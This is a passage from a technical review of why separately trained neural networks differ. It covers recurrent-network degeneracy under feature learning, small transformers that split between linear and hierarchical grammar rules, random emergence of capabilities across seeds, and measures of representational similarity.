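A network can reduce its loss in two ways. In lazy learning, its internal features (the patterns of activity that inputs produce) stay close to their random starting form, and training makes small adjustments that combine them into the right output. In feature learning, training reshapes the features. Harder tasks pushed the networks towards feature learning, so Huang and colleagues needed a way to vary feature learning while keeping the task the same.

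They used the maximal update parameterisation (μP), a set of rules for scaling initial weights, outputs and learning rates so that feature learning does not fade as a network gets wider. In their version, the output is

$$f=\frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi(h_i),$$

where $N$ is now the number of units, $\phi(h_i)$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_i$ is its output weight and $\gamma$ sets the strength of feature learning. The learning rate rises in proportion to $\gamma$.

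A larger $\gamma$ requires the units' activity to be more coordinated. If 100 units each contribute +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10 in size. When $\gamma=0.1$, an output of 1 requires a sum of $0.1\times100=10$, which random contributions often reach. When $\gamma=1$, it requires a sum of 100. If the contributions stay the same size, every unit must contribute +1, and training must reorganise the network's activity to achieve that.

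The researchers checked that $\gamma$ had the intended effect in two ways. Larger values moved the weights further from their starting points. They also changed the network's neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for each pair of inputs that indicates how much a training step on one would change the output for the other. In purely lazy learning, this table stays fixed. The researchers compared the tables before ($K_0$) and after ($K_f$) training with

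$$\text{kernel alignment}=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_fK_0)}{\lVert K_f\rVert_F\,\lVert K_0\rVert_F},$$

which equals 1 if the pattern in the table has not changed and falls as the pattern changes. It fell as $\gamma$ rose.

Stronger feature learning made the runs' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. The researchers' explanation is that lazy networks keep their own random features, whereas networks that learn features tend to learn similar ones but have to move their weights further to reach them.

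### Similar dynamics and more varied behaviour

In the 2024 version of their paper, which did not yet include the feature-learning experiments, Huang and colleagues argued that networks with similar dynamics should produce similar outputs on OOD inputs. The results for task complexity matched this expectation, but those for feature learning did not. As $\gamma$ increased, the dynamics became more alike while the OOD losses became more spread out.

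The February 2026 post is inconsistent about OOD behaviour at high $\gamma$. In one sentence, Huang and Rajan describe these networks as "converging on consistent neural dynamics and OOD behavior". In the next paragraph, they write that OOD behaviour diverges. The section's heading and figure, and the paper's summary table, all indicate that behavioural degeneracy rises, so the sentence about convergence appears to be a slip.

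They hypothesise that strong feature learning makes networks overfit the training task and become too sensitive to changes in it. Results in an appendix give this some support. On delayed discrimination, sine wave generation and path integration, a larger $\gamma$ raised both the mean and the standard deviation of the OOD loss, measured on longer trials, as expected if the networks were overfitting.

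Overfitting here would mean that a network had adapted too closely to the length of the training trials. This would explain a higher average loss, but not directly why runs with more similar dynamics differ more in how badly they fail. Tests at several lengths between the training length and twice that length could show whether the runs' performance diverges gradually or only after some point. Measuring dynamics on the longer trials could show whether their activity diverges too.

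The results for task complexity make the overfitting hypothesis harder to assess. Behavioural degeneracy fell on harder tasks, even though these tasks produced stronger feature learning, which on its own raises behavioural degeneracy. Some other effect of complexity must have outweighed that of feature learning, possibly the extra constraints on the solution or averaging over more channels.

The split also matters when choosing how to train a population of networks. Huang and Rajan recommend small networks or lazy learning to researchers who want a varied population, for instance to model differences between animals. Lazy learning does produce more varied dynamics, but by the study's measure it produces less varied losses on longer trials. It is therefore a poor choice for studying differences in how well individuals generalise.

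### Wider networks and penalised weights

Widening a network under ordinary scaling rules usually makes its learning lazier, so a simple comparison of small and large networks would mix the effects of width and feature learning. Huang and colleagues used μP with $\gamma=1$ to keep feature learning roughly constant while comparing networks of 64, 128 and 256 units. Wider networks were more consistent on all three measures. In the 2024 version, by contrast, larger networks had more varied dynamics on delayed discrimination.

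The reversal is also a problem for the simplest reading of the Contravariance Principle. A wider network has more ways to solve the same task, so variety would rise with width if it depended only on how many solutions exist. Huang and Rajan had predicted that variety would fall, based on earlier work showing that extra units help training get past saddle points, where the loss surface is flat but not at a minimum. On that account, width affects which solutions training finds more than it affects which solutions exist.

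The control for feature learning was imperfect. Kernel alignment changed by less than 0.1 across widths on three tasks, but on delayed discrimination, wider networks learned somewhat more lazily. The researchers point out that lazier learning raises dynamical degeneracy, so it cannot explain why dynamical degeneracy fell. But lazier learning also lowers behavioural and weight degeneracy, so it may account for part of the fall in both on that task.

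Weight degeneracy may also fall with width because of how the measure is normalised. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the distance between two matrices by the number of weights. Suppose the weights of two runs typically differ by 0.1 at every width. With 64 units, the distance is about 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, and dividing by 4,096 weights gives 0.0016. With 256 units, the same steps give 0.0004, a quarter as much, although the individual weights differ by the same amount. In an appendix about how far weights move in training, the researchers note that there is no obvious way to normalise such distances between matrices of different sizes.

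For the last factor, the researchers added a penalty on the recurrent weights to the training loss. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many of them to zero. The low-rank penalty is proportional to the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different patterns of activity. This penalty restricts the network to a few dominant patterns. The researchers reason that both penalties remove features the task does not need, so the runs have more in common.

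Both penalties lowered all three kinds of degeneracy on all four tasks. The drop in weight degeneracy is partly automatic, because halving every weight also halves the distance between any two networks. The drop in behavioural degeneracy is more informative, but it does not show that the networks generalised better. If a penalty made every flip-flop network lose its stored values soon after the trained length, all their outputs would decay to zero. The squared error on targets of +1 and −1 would then be 1 in every run, so behavioural degeneracy would be zero during that part of the trial.

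### Limits of the behavioural measure

Huang and Rajan describe behavioural degeneracy as variability in OOD responses, but they measure it using only each run's loss, which can miss large differences in output. In sine wave generation, for example, suppose that on a long trial one network's wave runs 60 degrees ahead of the target and another's runs 60 degrees behind. The mean squared error for a phase error of $\varphi$ is $1-\cos\varphi$, so both networks have a loss of 0.5, and the spread between their losses is zero. But their outputs are 120 degrees apart, and the mean squared difference between them is 1.5, three times either network's error.

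The standard deviation can also rise because all the losses have grown. On a sine wave, a small frequency error produces a phase error that builds up over time, and the loss grows roughly as the square of the frequency error. If strong feature learning doubled every run's frequency error, the mean loss and its standard deviation would both roughly quadruple. The researchers report higher mean losses for three tasks, as this explanation would predict.

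The 2024 version avoided this problem by using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. OOD behaviour also became more consistent on that measure as tasks became more complex. The result for complexity therefore does not depend on a change in the average loss, although averaging over channels could still contribute to it. The final version reports means and standard deviations for the feature-learning experiments, and the coefficient of variation calculated from them would show whether the runs diverged in relative terms.

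The standard deviation is also sensitive to outlier runs. If 49 networks have an OOD loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.14, but without the outlier it is zero. A rise in behavioural degeneracy could therefore mean that most runs had drifted apart or that one or two had failed badly. The paper's plots of individual losses are a better guide to which happened than its summary table.

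The apparent conflict between dynamics and behaviour may arise partly because the researchers compared dynamics on trials of the trained length but behaviour on longer ones, where small differences have time to build up. Suppose one network stores a value of 1 perfectly and another loses 0.1% of it at each step. Their DSA distance in this one-dimensional case is only 0.001. After 100 steps, the second network still holds 0.905, for a squared error of 0.009. After 200 steps, it holds 0.819, and the squared error is 3.6 times as large.

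DSA may also miss activity that matters for the output, because the researchers first discarded the patterns that account for the last 1% of the variance. Qian and Pehlevan found, in their theory of memory in recurrent networks, that the largest patterns of activity can be very different from those that affect the output, particularly in networks that use little activity. If this is true of Huang and colleagues' networks, some differences relevant to longer trials could be in the discarded patterns.

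Huang and colleagues estimated a noise floor for dynamics, the distance their method would give for identical networks. They split a single network's recorded activity in half and calculated the DSA distance between the halves. The 95% intervals for this distance lay between 0.006 and 0.016 on the flip-flop and between 0.048 and 0.102 on the sine wave. On average, the distances between halves were about a tenth of those between runs. For weights, they compared each matrix with a renumbered copy of itself and correctly obtained zero.

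The paper does not report a similar check for behaviour. One way to do this would be to test each network on two separate sets of long trials and measure how much its loss changed. The noise would probably be small with many trials per test, but it matters for judging slight differences between conditions.

Several of the study's checks on other networks and tasks also leave behaviour out:

- On a chaotic task, networks learned to predict the next step of the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which small differences grow rapidly. All four factors had the expected effects on dynamics and weights.
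- GRU networks showed the expected effects of task complexity on dynamics and weights when trained to generate sine waves.
- Networks with ordinary scaling instead of μP again had more similar dynamics and more different weights when feature learning was stronger. Greater width lowered both kinds of degeneracy except on the flip-flop, where learning became much lazier in the widest networks and their dynamics varied more.

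Experiments with two kinds of scaling and five tasks therefore support the finding that feature learning makes dynamics more consistent. The finding that it makes behaviour less consistent is based only on the μP networks and one kind of unfamiliar input, longer trials. Feature learning might well have a different effect with other changes to the input, such as higher pulses.

### Related work in 2026

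*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026), a later paper involving members of the same group, addresses a weakness in the original method, which does not account for how inputs affect a network's activity. Two networks with similar internal dynamics can therefore appear different if their inputs drive them differently. This could matter for the 3,400 networks, because each run learns its own input weights, so the same pulse may affect two networks differently. The new method separates the effect of the input from the network's own dynamics. Applying it to the same runs could show how much of their dynamical degeneracy comes from each.

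The other paper, *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026), analyses how noise inside a linear recurrent network affects what it learns. In a checklist submitted with the 2025 study, Huang and colleagues said they planned to analyse linear recurrent networks too, but to explain why stronger feature learning makes dynamics more similar and weights more different. Vastola and Rajan show that noise can favour some solutions over others that would otherwise be equally good, and that in some cases it determines whether a single best solution exists. The effect is strong when the initial weights are small, the setting that encourages feature learning. Noise during training is therefore a plausible fifth factor to vary in a study like Huang and colleagues'.

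## Small transformers that settle on different rules

Small transformers trained on an artificial grammar task can all be perfect on familiar sentences yet split into two groups on unfamiliar ones, with some runs right every time and others wrong every time. Neither the mean accuracy nor its standard deviation describes this split well.

A transformer is the kind of network used in BERT and today's large language models. It passes a sequence through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that determine how much each word draws on the others. Training a transformer with only a few layers takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times.

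### One training set, two rules

The task is question formation, which means turning a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. McCoy, Frank and Linzen first used it to study neural networks in 2018, with sentences generated from a simplified English grammar. A typical training example is:

- Statement: My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait.
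- Question: Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?

Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Here they pick the same word. They pick different words when another clause comes before the main verb:

- Statement: My unicorn who doesn't sing does move.
- Linear rule: Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?
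- Hierarchical rule: Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?

Only the hierarchical rule always gives correct English. Every question in the training data fits both rules, while every question in the OOD test fits only the hierarchical one. A run that follows either rule therefore scores 100% on new sentences like those in training. On the OOD test, a run scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule, 0% if it follows the linear rule, and about 25% if it guesses.

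In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), published in 2025 as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis used this task to study how the training data affect the outcome. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps, with the same 50 seeds in each condition. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the data order. Every run reached 100% accuracy on familiar sentences, whatever the training set.

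### The sentences that decide the rule

Half of the 100,000 training examples were questions. In the other half, the network had to repeat a statement unchanged. These copying examples could include sentences like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, because copying a sentence doesn't show how to turn it into a question.

Some of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. In a right-branching sentence, the noun just before a verb is usually its subject, so a network can predict the verb from that noun. In a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of which noun goes with which verb.

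The copying examples determined how the networks formed questions. No network scored above 75% on the OOD test when there were no copying examples or when all the copied sentences were right-branching. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

Very small changes to the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded sentences with right-branching ones, 500 sentences out of 50,000, made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With 99% right-branching sentences, runs consistently scored 0%. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded sentences raised accuracy to about 25%, but only because the networks no longer followed any rule, including the wrong one.

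Qin and colleagues found a similar effect with tense inflection, where a network must change a past-tense sentence to the present. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles" to agree with "zebra", but a network that uses only the nearest noun produces "smile". When a clause separated the subject from the verb in a test sentence, networks produced the right form with every training mixture. When a short phrase like "behind the peacocks" separated them, networks did so only after training on enough centre-embedded sentences. Runs that agree on one kind of unfamiliar sentence can therefore disagree on another.

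### Runs that settle and runs that keep swinging

On the original question-formation data, all the runs followed the linear rule for a time. Soon after the training loss levelled off, their OOD accuracy was 0%. It then began to rise, but in many runs it swung widely while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed flat. In some runs it was still swinging at the end of training, even though the learning rate had fallen almost to zero.

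The late switch resembles grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right, long after its training accuracy peaks. Here the network switches from one rule to another instead of from memorising to a rule.

To measure the swings, the researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation of its OOD accuracy:

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t-\text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

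$\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy at test $t$, and $|T|$ is the number of tests, about 150 in a full run. A run that stays at 0% and then jumps once to 100% has a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007, so a single switch of rules counts as stable. A run whose accuracy moves by 20 points between each test and the next throughout training has a total variation of 0.2.

Across five mixtures of copied sentences, the stable runs all ended at either 0% or 100%. Less stable runs tended to finish further from both extremes. Mixtures dominated by one kind of sentence produced more stable runs than balanced mixtures did. With 10% right-branching sentences, some stable runs followed the linear rule and others the hierarchical one.

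This link between stability and rules could arise partly because a run at 50% can move in either direction, while a run at 100% can only fall. Choosing only stable runs would then favour extreme scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, since other training sets produced runs that were stable at intermediate scores. Qin and colleagues also note that the two clusters are clear only after the unstable runs are removed.

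An unstable run's final score depends on when training stopped. Some of the spread between seeds in these experiments therefore comes from variation within single runs. Testing several checkpoints from late in each run would show how much.

### How many sentence structures it takes

The researchers then varied the number of different sentence structures among the copied examples while keeping the number of examples at 50,000. They represented each structure as a syntax tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, although they share no words.

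They measured how many runs had settled on a rule with a rule-commitment ratio, the share of runs that scored above 95% or below 5% on the OOD test. With $s_i$ for the score of run $i$ and $N$ for the number of runs,

$$\text{rule commitment}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s_i>0.95\ \text{or}\ s_i<0.05\big].$$

When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the results fell into three regimes:

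| Distinct syntax trees | Course of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | Networks memorise structures and follow no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Results vary widely between runs |
| 50 or more | Stable | Most runs follow the hierarchical rule |

To check that the first group had memorised structures, the researchers compared the tree of each OOD sentence with those in the copied examples, counting the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Networks trained with a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with the same or a similar tree, but their accuracy fell to the guessing level of 25% on sentences with very different trees. After training with five trees, accuracy no longer depended on the number of changes.

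The three regimes appeared again when 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching and only the centre-embedded 1% varied in structure. The networks trained on the most varied data now settled on the linear rule, so they were consistently wrong. In both experiments, varied training data made the runs more alike, but the rule they shared depended on which kind of sentence dominated. The rule-commitment ratio would be 100% whether all the runs followed the linear rule, all followed the hierarchical rule, or half followed each, so it should be reported with the share of correct runs.

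### Why the standard deviation misleads

Suppose that a share $p$ of runs scores 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is $p$. Each successful run lies $1-p$ above the mean and each failed run lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
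| 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

If each training run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, a method that succeeds 10% of the time has the same standard deviation across runs, 0.3, as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% increases the standard deviation to 0.5, so anyone who took low spread as a sign of reliability would mistake the improvement for a setback.

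The mean distinguishes 10% from 90%, but even the mean and standard deviation together do not show whether the scores form two clusters. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, and so do scores from runs where half score 0.21 and half score 0.79. A histogram of the individual scores shows the difference.

The share of successful runs is the most useful single number, provided the report states what counts as success. For a share $p$ of $N$ runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. If 5 runs out of 50 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Small samples can also miss a cluster altogether. If one run in ten learns a rule, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none of five runs will learn it.

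Hartigan's dip test, introduced by J. A. and P. M. Hartigan in 1985, checks whether a set of scores has more than one peak. It starts from the cumulative curve $F(x)$, the share of runs that score $x$ or less. It then looks for the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve $G(x)$ comes closest to $F$. The dip is the largest gap that remains between the two:

$$D=\min_{G\ \text{single-peaked}}\ \max_x\,|F(x)-G(x)|.$$

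The test compares this value with the dips in random samples of the same size from a distribution without separate peaks. A dip much larger than these is evidence of at least two clusters.

When the runs form two tight clusters, the dip equals half the smaller cluster's share of the runs. It is 0.25 for an even split and 0.05 when the smaller cluster contains one run in ten. Chance alone often produces a dip of about 0.05 in a sample of 50, so the test can miss a small cluster that is obvious in the histogram. A significant result also does not show where the clusters lie, because two groups at 60% and 70% can produce one just as two groups at 0% and 100% can.

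### Counting and adding beyond the trained length

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, published in 2026 as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used two-cluster results to explain why some test scores jump suddenly when language models reach a certain size, while most improve smoothly as models get larger. Some researchers believe that models become able to learn a new skill at that size, and others that the jump is an artefact of how the test is scored. Zhao and colleagues propose that the chance of learning the skill rises gradually with size, but that the model in any single run either learns it or doesn't. Researchers see a jump because they usually train only one model of each size.

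The researchers tested this idea on two simple tasks, counting and addition. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and must write out every number from the first to the second. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the main test used sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and was tested on 40-digit numbers. It wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, and each digit carried a label for its position, because earlier work had found that both changes help transformers with longer sums. The researchers trained each network size from 250 random seeds on counting and 200 on addition.

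None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers. When the researchers increased the layers to three, or the attention heads per layer to two, some runs succeeded and formed a second cluster. The share of runs in that cluster grew as the networks got larger still.

A gradual change can look sudden. Suppose the success rate at four successive sizes is 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. The most common result changes from failure to success between the second size and the third, although the success rate rises by only 10 points. With a single run at each size, the first success could come at any of the four sizes, or not at all. In the counting experiment, the results for one seed number jumped abruptly with size, while those for another rose almost in a straight line. Reusing a seed number at a new size gives unrelated initial weights, so the results for each seed number are a series of separate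 draws.

In the addition results, the share of successful runs still rises sharply between two layers and three. Zhao and colleagues interpret this rise as marking the minimum capacity for the task. Their account therefore explains jumps above this minimum, but not why the successful cluster first appears so abruptly.

The spread across seeds rises and then falls as the success rate climbs. For example, if 0% of small networks, 50% of medium ones and 95% of large ones succeed, the standard deviations are 0, 0.5 and 0.22. In the counting results, spread was low at both ends of this range. All the single-layer networks were nearly perfect at length 30 but failed at length 60, and at the greatest widths and depths the failing cluster disappeared.

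The success rate did not always rise with size either. Among four-layer networks trained to count, it fell over an intermediate range of widths and then recovered, whereas Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks became steadily more consistent across runs as width increased. The average score of the successful runs, those above 50%, kept rising throughout. The overall mean is therefore misleading in this intermediate range. It fell because fewer of the wider networks had learned to count to 60, although those that had were better at it.

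However, the average among successful runs can rise even if no run improves. If some runs slip from 60% to 40%, they no longer count as successful, and the average of the remaining runs is higher. This matters little when the two clusters are far apart and few runs lie near the threshold, but it is a reason to look at the histograms as well.

### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

Zhao and colleagues scored these tasks by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every part of it is right. This can create the appearance of two clusters. Suppose a network gets each of 40 digits right with the same probability, independently of the others:

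| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all 40 are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

If per-digit accuracy varied smoothly from 90% to 99.9% across networks, their exact-match scores would range from almost zero to almost perfect, with many runs clustered near the two ends.

To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the analysis with scores that have no pass mark. For each answer, they took the lowest probability that the network gave to any correct token (a digit, number or symbol in the sequence), then averaged over answers. They used the lowest because averaging over a whole sequence would hide the rare errors. They also examined the loss itself. The two clusters remained clear on addition but were less distinct on counting, where the failing runs had a wide range of losses. Scoring with a pass mark therefore makes the split sharper but does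 not create it, though the evidence for this is stronger for addition than for counting.

### Deeper grammar models agree with themselves more than with each other

The same researchers returned to question formation with 80 seeds per condition and twice as many training steps. When 10% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the average OOD accuracy rose from near zero to about 80%, but individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, some runs followed the linear rule.

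They then kept the share of centre-embedded sentences at 90% and changed the number of layers. The scores of three-layer networks formed one cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The two clusters also appeared in the loss and were statistically significant under the dip test. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule fully. The larger ones applied a rule consistently, but the seed still affected which one.

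Deeper networks can vary more in their scores than shallower ones while disagreeing less on individual sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that every three-layer run gets 70% of the sentences right and its errors are unrelated to those of other runs. Their scores then don't vary, but two runs differ in whether they get a sentence right on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of sentences. Now suppose that 85% of six-layer runs always follow the hierarchical rule and 15% always follow the linear one. The standard deviation of their scores is 36 points, but two randomly chosen runs differ on only 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 26% of sentences.

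### Evidence from larger language models

Zhao and colleagues also looked for clusters in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Pretraining such a model many times was too expensive, so they took the finished models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. The output layer turns the model's internal activity into predictions of the next word. They then trained each whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

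MMLU requires both knowledge of a subject and the ability to answer in the right format, and earlier work had linked the sudden jumps to the format. Across 80 reinitialisations of the smaller model, the MMLU results formed clusters. Measuring loss instead of accuracy revealed further clusters among the low-scoring models, particularly when multiple-choice questions made up only 5% of the training mixture. Loss on the training text was distributed across the models with a single smooth peak, so the clusters did not simply reflect how well the models had trained overall.

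Replacing the top layers only approximates independent training, because all 80 models started with the same lower layers and most of what Qwen2.5 had learned. They differed mainly in how they relearned to produce answers, so the experiment does not measure how much models would vary if every layer had started from scratch. For the larger model, the researchers had only 20 runs per mixture and drew some of the results as smoothed curves, which can show several bumps by chance in a sample that small. The MMLU results are also weak evidence of how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, because the training mixture included questions in the same format.

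Fully independent runs show a similar pattern on much simpler skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten separately pretrained versions of each of five Pythia language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten versions did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of about a quarter at either size.

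Baherwani and colleagues tested saved versions from throughout training and found that the skill appeared suddenly, at a different point in each run and earlier on average in larger models. Some runs that lack a skill at the end of training may therefore learn it if trained for longer, in which case part of the variation between runs comes from when training stopped. The researchers traced the jump to attention by copying attention patterns from just after the jump into the version saved just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. Their tests covered only elementary skills, in models far smaller than current ones.

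### Rules that nobody planned for

The researchers who designed the question-formation test had two rules in mind. Runs can also settle on a rule that the experimenter did not anticipate, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a study of whether attention patterns can predict which rule a network follows. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The training strings fitted two rules:

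- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: in addition, every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match.

The string "(())" satisfies both rules, and "())(" satisfies only equal count. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, while every OOD string satisfied only equal count. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On OOD strings, most followed one of the two rules, but a third cluster of networks answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one. These networks answered "true" to "())(" and "false" to ")()(", although both strings have two opening and two closing brackets.

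These networks could not have used the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. The rule is right about some OOD strings and wrong about others, so its score is intermediate. A rule-commitment ratio would therefore count these networks as having no rule, but comparing their answers string by string reveals the cluster, because the answers are nearly identical.

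The third cluster contained only single-layer networks trained without weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small. Adding weight decay made the networks' behaviour on OOD strings more consistent, shifting networks with one or three layers towards equal count and those with two towards nesting. The 270 networks came from 18 combinations of settings, with 15 runs each, so differences across all the networks reflect both settings and seeds.

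The type of network also affects which rule is learned. On a similar task with a counting rule and a nesting rule, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports that LSTM networks consistently learned the nesting rule, while transformers varied with their settings and seeds. The LSTMs' preference for one rule is the kind of built-in preference that McCoy, Min and Linzen had hoped would make BERT runs more alike.

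Runs do not always fall into clusters, even on tasks with exact rules. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to their neighbours. For two of the eight patterns tested, some runs learned the true rule and others learned a consistent alternative. In a second experiment on chains of arithmetic operations, results varied continuously from seed to seed. The paper suggests that the second task guided training more reliably because it showed the intermediate steps.

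### Two multiplication tables with the same training data

An experiment on multiplication tables shows that a training run may only rarely find either of two exact rules. A simpler example uses the numbers 0 to 3, which can be added by wrapping around after 3, so that 3 + 2 gives 1, or by writing them in binary and adding without carrying. The two methods agree on 12 of the 16 possible sums and disagree on the other four, such as 1 + 1, which gives 2 by the first method and 0 by the second. A network trained only on the 12 sums where the methods agree could use either method for the other four.

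The experiment used two larger tables, each defining a mathematical group, which is a set of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them. One table contained the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. The other combined the same 120 elements by a different rule. The tables agreed on 7,920 of their 14,400 entries, or 55%, and these entries formed the training set. The networks were simpler than transformers, with a single hidden layer. Each training step used all the training data, so the runs differed only in their initial weights.

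Of 100 runs, about 4% learned the first table in full and about 6% learned the second. The other 90% memorised the training entries without fully learning either table. With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. A larger experiment, with 10,000 runs on two tables of 24 elements, found a preference. In that experiment, 6.5% of runs learned the table for rearranging four objects, 0.5% learned the alternative, and 93% learned neither.

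One explanation is that networks tend to learn simpler solutions. The runs that learned the more popular table did tend to have smaller weights, lower training loss and a lower complexity estimate, which is based on how sharply the loss rises around the solution. But many runs that learned neither table also had low training loss and a low complexity estimate, so these measures could not identify which runs had learned a table. Training loss and the complexity estimate were also too closely correlated for the experiment to separate their effects.

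The researchers slightly changed each run's weights at different points in training and let it continue, to find out when its outcome was decided. The outcome became resistant to these changes well before the test results showed which table the network was learning. Once a run had learned either table in full, its answers stopped changing, like those of the stable grammar runs. Many of the other runs kept changing their answers on untrained entries, but some did not and may have settled on a simple rule that matched neither table.

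The researchers also tested whether a network would keep a table it had already learned. They first trained networks on a random sample of entries from the whole 120-element table for rearranging five objects, and the networks reliably learned all of it. Training then continued on only the entries where the two tables agreed. About 7% of the networks lost part of the table, though they remained perfect on the entries still used in training, and a few of these later relearned it.

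## Whether similar internals predict similar behaviour

If networks with similar internals also behave similarly on unfamiliar inputs, researchers could compare their internals on familiar inputs to predict where they will disagree on unfamiliar ones. In Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks, stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike but the losses on longer trials more varied, which is a reason to doubt this link. Several other studies have tested the link by measuring internal similarity and OOD behaviour in the same runs.

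### How internals and behaviour can come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the relation exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer. Its output is $W_2W_1x$, where $W_1$ turns the input $x$ into hidden activity and $W_2$ turns that activity into the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1.$$

The matrix $Q$ reshapes the hidden activity, and the new output weights undo the change. Two such networks can have very different hidden activity and still give the same output for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. In one demonstration, researchers arranged a network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task.

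Networks can also have matching internals on the training data and behave differently on other inputs. Suppose an input has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero throughout training, like the corner pixel that was always black. A single hidden unit computes $h=x_1+cx_2$, and the output is $h$. Every value of $c$ gives the same activity and output on the training data, but on the input (1, 1), a network with $c=0$ outputs 1 and a network with $c=5$ outputs 6. These two networks would score as identical on any similarity measure that uses only training activity.

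Braun and colleagues show that the weights on such unused input directions can take any value, even in networks with the smallest possible hidden activity and output weights. An extra requirement, such as minimising the total size of all the weights, sets the weights on those directions to zero.

They also found that robustness to noise in the weights forces different networks to represent a task in the same way, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results.

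### Three ways to compare activity

To compare two runs, researchers usually feed both the same inputs and record the activity of one layer in each. This gives two matrices, $A$ and $B$, with a row for each unit and a column for each input. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) centred the activity, scaled each matrix to the same overall size and compared three kinds of similarity measure.

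Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units in one network that correlates best with a weighted sum of units in the other. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With $\rho_i$ for the correlation of pair $i$ and $p$ for the number of pairs, the simplest distance is

$$d_{\text{CCA}}=1-\frac{1}{p}\sum_i\rho_i.$$

A variant called PWCCA gives more weight to pairs that account for more of the activity.

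Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table for each network that records how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs. It then measures how well the two tables agree. In its linear form, the distance is

$$d_{\text{CKA}}=1-\frac{\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert AA^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^{\top}\rVert_F}.$$

The Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible:

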